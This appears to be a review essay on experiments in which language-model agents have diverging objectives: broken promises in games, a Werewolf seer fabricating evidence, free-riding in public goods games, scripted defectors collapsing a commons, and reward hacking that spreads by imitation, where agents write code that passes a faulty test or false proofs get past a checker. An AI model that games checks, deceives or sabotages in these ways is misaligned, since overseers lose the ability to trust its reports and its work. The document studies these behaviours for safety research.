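Another source of evidence is whether an agent does what it announced. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine language models a public promise and the other players' promises, then asked for a private final action. The six games, for three to five players, included a public goods game and a fishery that collapses if the total catch is too large. Breaking a promise carried no penalty.

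They classified each broken promise by its effect on the agent and on the group, assuming that everyone else kept their word. In the four-agent public goods game, for example, promising to contribute and then keeping the unit gains the agent 0.5 and costs the group 1, which makes it selfish. The models broke 56.6 percent of promises overall. The last column below gives how often they broke a promise in each way when the game allowed it:

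| Type of deviation | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Rate when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Does not lose | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Gains | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | Does not gain | 19.3% |

The models were about half as likely to take a private gain when it hurt the group as when it helped the group. This is some evidence of restraint, but the rates come from different games, and the win-win opportunities were often in games with simpler choices.

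The overall rate of broken promises is harder to interpret because the experimenters assigned the promises. In their public goods game, the promises ranged from 0 to 5 tokens. An agent that always contributes nothing breaks five of these six promises, or 83 percent, even if it ignores them. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had this rate at every group size. Qwen3-30B broke no promises in that game. But in another game it kept about 80 percent of its promises even though breaking them would have helped it without hurting the group, so it may have just repeated the announced number.

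The prompts also told the models to maximise their own payout, so a selfish deviation shows that a model followed that instruction over its assigned promise. It is weak evidence of what the model would value without the instruction. In most cases, the models' written reasoning showed little awareness that they were breaking a promise.

Some apparent sabotage may be a failed gamble. In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets 0, while a player who doesn't volunteer gets 1 if someone else does. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets −5. An agent that breaks its promise to volunteer when nobody else has promised counts as a saboteur, but it may have expected another player to volunteer.

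### What choices leave open

Even if an agent never makes mistakes, its behavior can be consistent with more than one objective. For example, an observer who sees two agents defect cannot tell whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or in the modified game described earlier, which has the same best responses but no conflict of interest.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the limits of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. Several reward functions typically fit the same behaviour, so more observations of that behaviour cannot single one out. An incorrect model of how the agent chooses can also make the inferred reward function wrong.

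Allocation tasks, which ask an agent to choose between whole outcomes, would distinguish the two games in principle. But the models that Abels and colleagues tested chose differently in allocation tasks and in games. Conversation is not a reliable substitute either, because hidden objectives are hard to infer from public talk in the party game Werewolf.

Behaviour can also change with the stakes. In an experiment in India, one person proposed how to split a sum of money and another could accept or reject the offer. If the second person rejected it, both got nothing. The sums ranged from about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sums grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders became less likely to reject low offers. An estimate of proposers' generosity based on the smallest sums would have been too high for the largest.

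With language models, the agent itself may also change. GPT-5.1 passed at every turn in the version of the centipede game that ends with an equal split. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the pot from the third turn on.

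## What language-model agents do when objectives diverge

A group of language-model agents can produce a bad result because their objectives differ, they plan poorly, or they copy one another. The damage may look the same in each case. Experiments can separate these causes by changing the objective in an agent's prompt, the payoffs of the game, or what the agent sees, one at a time.

### One changed objective in Werewolf

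In *Even More Deception*, the clearest test of a changed objective, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) rewrote one player's objective in the party game Werewolf without changing its role, its abilities or the rules. The eight players are four ordinary villagers, a seer, a doctor and two werewolves. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, the seer learns one player's role and the doctor protects one player. Each day the players talk and then vote on whom to expel. The village side wins by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the surviving players.

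The chosen player's objective was its team's victory, its own survival whichever team won, or its team's defeat. Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini each played 30 games for every combination of role and objective.

The village side won about 71 percent of games when every player worked for its own team. When one village player cared only about surviving, the win rate fell by an average of 13.75 percentage points. But each combination of model and village role was tested in 30 games, and chance could explain the difference in eleven of the twelve combinations. When a village player tried to make its own team lose, the win rate fell by a statistically significant amount in all twelve.

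The harm depended on the player's role. Among village players with the survival objective, doctors did the most harm because they used their protection on themselves. Gemma's doctor did so 70 percent of the time, up from 15 percent, and Qwen's did so 38 percent of the time, up from 6 percent. Players with the survival objective didn't live significantly longer. Among the saboteurs, the seer did the most harm, lowering the village's win rate by up to 57 percentage points. It typically earned trust with honest reports and then invented evidence against innocent players.

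A werewolf that cared only about itself had the opposite effect in two models, where its team won more often than when both werewolves were loyal. The village won 40 percent of these games with Gemma and 33 percent with Qwen. The selfish werewolf's objective still largely agreed with its team's, because a werewolf can survive to the end only if its team wins. Selfish werewolves also kept their distance from their partners, which may have made them harder to identify.

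The other players rarely noticed when a player's objective had changed. Fauchard and colleagues asked them twice a day whether anyone was pursuing an objective that didn't fit their role, and more than 90 percent of the answers were no. The private reasoning of players with different objectives fell into clearly separate groups, but their public statements overlapped almost completely. Changing a player's objective also changed their votes, but votes were secret.

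### Reasoning models as free-riders

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the model while keeping the instructions and payoffs the same. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group. Agents first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Giving a reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while punishing cost 1 token and took 3 from the recipient. The prompt explained the rules but set no goal.

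If all seven agents join the same group, a contributor gets back 0.23 of each token. Leaving rewards and punishments aside, an agent must then value another agent's tokens at 0.56 of its own before contributing is worthwhile, compared with one third in the four-agent game. The averages for each model were:

| Model | Contribution out of 20 | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
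| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. They contributed less than the other four models. o1-mini's contributions fell towards zero over the game, and its explanation was that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

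The paper concludes that better reasoning can undermine cooperation, but its comparison does not isolate reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. The three versions of o3-mini come closest to a controlled test. Their average contribution rose with reasoning effort, but free-riding did not change steadily with it. The results for high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each come from a single run.

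High contributions did not always lead to high welfare either. With o3-mini at its high setting, contributions alone should have given each agent about 47.5 tokens per round, but agents ended with 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably accounts for the difference, since each punishment token removes 4 tokens from the group, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another.

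It's also unclear whether the cooperative models contributed in order to benefit the other agents. When GPT-4o classified the agents' stated reasons, it found an argument for cooperation in 91.5 percent of the cooperative models' contribution decisions and an appeal to higher payoffs in 84.5 percent. Llama wrote that contributing everything would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". Contributing doesn't by itself raise the contributor's payoff, though it could do so indirectly if other agents reward large contributors. Some of the cooperation may therefore have come from a mistake about the payoffs or from the prospect of rewards.

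In a follow-up with Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs by varying the multiplier, the endowment, and the cost and strength of punishment. Llama kept contributing and o1-mini kept defecting, so each model's usual behavior mattered more than the size of the incentive over the range tested.

### From GovSim to scripted defectors

Experiments with language models in a commons began with GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues released in 2024. In each round, agents discuss how to manage a fishery, a pasture or a polluted environment, and then each decides how much to take or pollute. Most groups failed to preserve the resource. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, note that groups cooperated better when the prompt stated what would happen if everyone acted the same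 way, such as the lake being empty if everyone fished more than a certain amount. This addition didn't change the payoffs, so poor foresight probably caused part of the original failure.

Some later models no longer need this help. In a 2025 study, groups of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini preserved the resource for all 12 rounds and never took more than it could sustain. That study, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues' *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), then made one of the four agents uncooperative and left the payoffs alone. The agent might be greedy, deceptive, threatening or vengeful, might rush to take resources first, or might panic about scarcity. The next table averages over these six behaviours:

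| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Excessive harvests, all cooperative | Excessive harvests, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

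A single defector halved how long the most stable groups survived. Mistral 7B's groups collapsed in the first round with or without one.

The uncooperative agent received a new objective and a turn-by-turn plan for what to say and how much to take. Before each simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several such plans, discarded the invalid ones and chose the best, which it then revised during the game. One greedy plan was to take 25 units a turn until the resource ran out in turn 7, for a total of 145. Members of fully cooperative GPT groups collected 120 each over the whole game, so the plan would have given the defector more than they got and left less for the others in its group.

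The experiment is therefore more a measure of how well a group withstands a defector than of what a model does when its objective changes. Better plans did much more damage. With GPT-4.1-mini in the fishery, an unrefined plan cut a combined score for system health to 51 percent of its cooperative level, and the full planning method cut it to 16 percent. Collapse came fastest with greedy agents and with agents that rushed to take resources first. Vengeful agents did the least damage because they waited for someone else to break the limit.

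### Fixed objectives and a biased compromise

Agents with different objectives can also spoil a result without taking anything from one another. In *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives*, two agents take turns improving a shared solution, each moving it a small step towards its own target. Progress stops when their steps cancel out.

In the simplest case the solution is a single number. If the targets are $w^*$ and $u^*$ and the strengths of the two pulls are $s_W$ and $s_U$, small steps lead to

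$$x = \frac{s_W w^* + s_U u^*}{s_W + s_U}.$$

Suppose two agents edit a report, one aiming for 1,000 words and the other for 2,000, and the first pulls three times as strongly. The report settles at 1,250 words, which is 250 words from the first agent's target and 750 from the second's. More turns do not help, because each agent keeps undoing the other's last change.

When the solution has several dimensions, the strengths become matrices $S_W$ and $S_U$, which depend on the examples in each agent's prompt. Writing $\Delta = u^* - w^*$ and $S = S_W + S_U$, the squared distances from the two targets are

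$$\lVert x - w^*\rVert^2 = \Delta^\top S_U S^{-2} S_U \Delta, \qquad \lVert x - u^*\rVert^2 = \Delta^\top S_W S^{-2} S_W \Delta.$$

Each agent ends up furthest from its target in the directions where the other agent pulls harder. In 1,000 simulated interactions, the final errors grew as the angle between the two targets widened. Both agents had some error even when their targets were about 6 degrees apart.

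The compromise depends on both objectives staying fixed. The paper also constructs a helper that chooses a new target every turn, based on the other agent's latest moves, and brings that agent directly to its goal.

These results come from small networks trained to solve linear regression problems. The paper also reports tests with GPT-5-mini, but the model received the formula and returned the next step as a list of numbers. Those tests show that a language model can carry out the updates, but not that agents discussing a report or a plan behave this way.

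### Draining a shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) kept the objective the same and varied the scarcity of a resource, which changed the payoffs. Four copies of a model each managed a home that produced electricity by day and needed it at night. Each agent had instructions to keep its own home supplied throughout the run. It could store energy, add to or draw from a shared reserve, or switch off some of its demand. The agents could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals.

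The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and refilled fastest when half full. After using their own daytime surplus, the homes together needed another 11 kilowatt-hours per round. The researchers set the fastest possible refill above, at or below that amount. They scored each run by how far the reserve fell below the half-full level on average, as a share of that level:

| Fastest refill per round (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish benchmark, patient | Selfish benchmark, impatient |
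|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.00 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

Each model's figures are averages over ten runs of 24 rounds. At the lowest refill rate, the agents almost emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs. This hurt the agents themselves, who then had to buy energy from the grid, at least 93 percent of it in the second half of the run.

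The last two columns show why Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not blame selfishness alone. The researchers calculated what agents would do if each cared only about its own supply. Such agents preserve the reserve if service in each round counts 95 percent as much as service in the round before, but at 90 percent they drain it about as badly as Grok-4.3 did. The saving needed was small. At the lowest refill rate, the homes needed 1.83 kilowatt-hours more than the reserve could replace, or about 0.46 each, and each home could switch off up to 3 kilowatt-hours.

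Poor planning is therefore the most likely cause, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from misunderstanding how the reserve refills or failing to coordinate. The benchmarks also treat buying a unit from the grid as twice as bad as switching off a unit of demand, and they assume an endless future. The agents never saw these assumptions and did not know how long the run would last. An agent that expected the run to end soon, or that disliked switching off demand more than the benchmarks assume, would have had a reason to draw more from the reserve.

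At the lowest refill rate, a higher reasoning effort setting cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no significant difference for GPT-5.4-mini or Grok-4.3.

### Copying successful or approved behaviour

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without any change in their objectives or payoffs. Gupta and colleagues include this in a successor to GovSim, in which agents don't receive a table of payoffs and learn partly from how others fare. In the version with simple rule-based agents, agent $i$ meets agent $k$ at random and copies its strategy with probability

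$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta(P_k - P_i)}},$$

where $P_k$ and $P_i$ are their recent payoffs and $\delta$ is the strength of the tendency to copy success.

In the four-agent public goods game, a non-contributor always earns 1 more than a contributor in the same group. With $\delta = 1$, a contributor that meets a non-contributor copies it 73 percent of the time, while a non-contributor that meets a contributor copies it 27 percent of the time. Contributions tend to die out even though no agent calculates how much contributing reduces its own payoff. In the simulations, punishment limited over-harvesting, and cooperation faded once the researchers turned punishment off.

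In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested copying among language-model agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a problem they could not solve as specified. Most experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, and 7 percent of its agents cheated when working alone.

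Teams shared a record of earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap may come from the problems themselves, because a team whose problem invites cheating is more likely both to have a cheat in its record and to cheat again.

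Experiments in which researchers planted the record avoid that difficulty. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The starting rate of 44 percent was so high because one sentence told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 agents who saw this sentence and had no teammates, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and didn't see the sentence. Some of what looks like imitation may therefore be agents learning what the checker rewards. Their official objective stayed the same, but their beliefs about what counted as success may have changed.

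Approval cannot fully explain why agents copy cheats. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still copied the approach. Vaid suggests that a cheat in the record also gives agents a method, because it contains working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

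Warnings worked well if they came early. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent.

Interaction can bias a group even if its members' payoffs are identical. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which pairs of agents repeatedly chose between two words, and both gained if they chose the same one. Each agent remembered its recent encounters. The researchers simulated large groups using choice probabilities taken from real models.

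Either word would have worked equally well, but groups often settled on one more than the other, sometimes the one that individual agents had initially favoured less. The bias grew with group size. For one pair of words, groups based on GPT-4o settled on the same word in 63 percent of runs at the smallest size shown and in every run at the largest. Small groups tended to follow whichever word got an early lead by chance. In large groups these early leads averaged out, and the models' shared way of responding to past encounters determined the result.

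### Which results an overlap measure would have predicted

The experiments fall into three groups by cause, although the public goods study doesn't fit neatly into any of them:

| Study | Objective changed? | Payoffs changed? | Most likely cause | Predictable from objective overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fauchard and colleagues | Yes, for one player | No | Different objectives | Mostly the direction, not the size |
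| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | Yes, with a script | No | Different objectives | The direction, not the speed of collapse |
| *Convergence dynamics* | Yes, by assumption | No | Different objectives | Yes, if the strength of each pull is known |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | No | Only in a follow-up | Unclear | Not from the token payoffs |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | No | Yes, through scarcity | Poor planning | Not by a long-run measure |
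| Vaid | No | No | Imitation and perceived approval | The temptation, not the spread |
| Flint and colleagues | No | No | Shared responses to past choices | No |

If a player in Werewolf works for its own team's defeat, its objective has a correlation of −1 with the team's, so any overlap measure would predict harm. The correlation is the same whether the player is an ordinary villager or a seer, but a seer can do more damage because the others believe what it reports. Predicting the size of the harm requires a separate measure of how much an agent's actions can change the result.

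In the public goods study, every model faced the same token payoffs, so a measure based on them gives every model the same score. If each agent contributed everything or nothing at random in a single group of seven, the correlation between one agent's payoff and welfare would be 0.24. Under the free-riding condition, agents interested only in tokens should contribute nothing when there are no rewards or punishments. o1-mini came close to contributing nothing, but Llama did not. Estimating how much weight each model gives to others could distinguish the models, but the estimate requires observing their choices first.

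For the energy reserve, the prediction depends on the time horizon. Within a single round, drawing more energy helps the agent that draws it and leaves less for everyone, so a one-round measure would have shown a conflict and correctly predicted trouble. Over a long run, patient selfish agents preserve the reserve, so a measure applied to whole strategies would have predicted success. That measure would have described the incentives correctly, but the agents did not act on them.

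A designer could find the conflict in Vaid's faulty tests in advance. Code was accepted only if it passed the test, and correct code always failed, so an agent could get code accepted on these problems only by breaking the rules. That conflict was the same before and after an agent saw a teammate's cheat, so it cannot explain the jump in cheating. In the word game, the agents' payoffs overlap completely. The bias matters only if the system objective includes fairness between the two words, which no agent's payoff covers.

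### Toy games and deployed systems

Results from prompts and small games may not carry over to agents doing real work. This concern is strongest for experiments that assign an agent a bad objective. Such experiments show what the agent can do with that objective and whether others notice, but not how often a deployed agent would acquire one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not assign a goal, but they ran their experiments from January to March 2025 on models that are now old.

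Model rankings may not carry over from one study to another. Claude Opus 5.5 completely resisted copying in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A good result for one model in one setting is therefore weak evidence about a developer's models in general.

The objection is weaker against Vaid's study, in which agents read files, ran tests and submitted code much as they do in ordinary software work. Something similar happened in a larger research system, where Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematical problems with a shared library that stored every accepted proof. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. These proofs entered the library, where other agents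 found them while looking for good techniques.

The technology site tbreak reports that the agents had honestly solved 37 problems before the exploit spread, and then used it to clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents objected. They checked suspicious proofs, warned others, filed complaints and proposed stricter verification, but they could not remove false proofs or block the agents that submitted them. The research project had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many agents would have cheated on their own.

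Evidence from agents with real stakes is more limited. Anthropic's market among its employees involved real goods and money, but buyers and sellers had opposed interests in the price from the start, and the main finding was about unequal ability.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* examines cases in which unwanted behaviour appears to have passed between agents. In one, agents shared exploits on a message board, and an OpenAI agent's recorded reasoning shows it using exploits that other agents had suggested. The foundation says it is unclear how strongly the board influenced agents, because those that found it were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid could rule out this explanation in the planted-record experiments by deciding which agents saw a cheat. The foundation has found no evidence that any agent in the message-board case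 tried to report or stop the others, and it suggests this may also be because the agents that found the board were already inclined to cheat.
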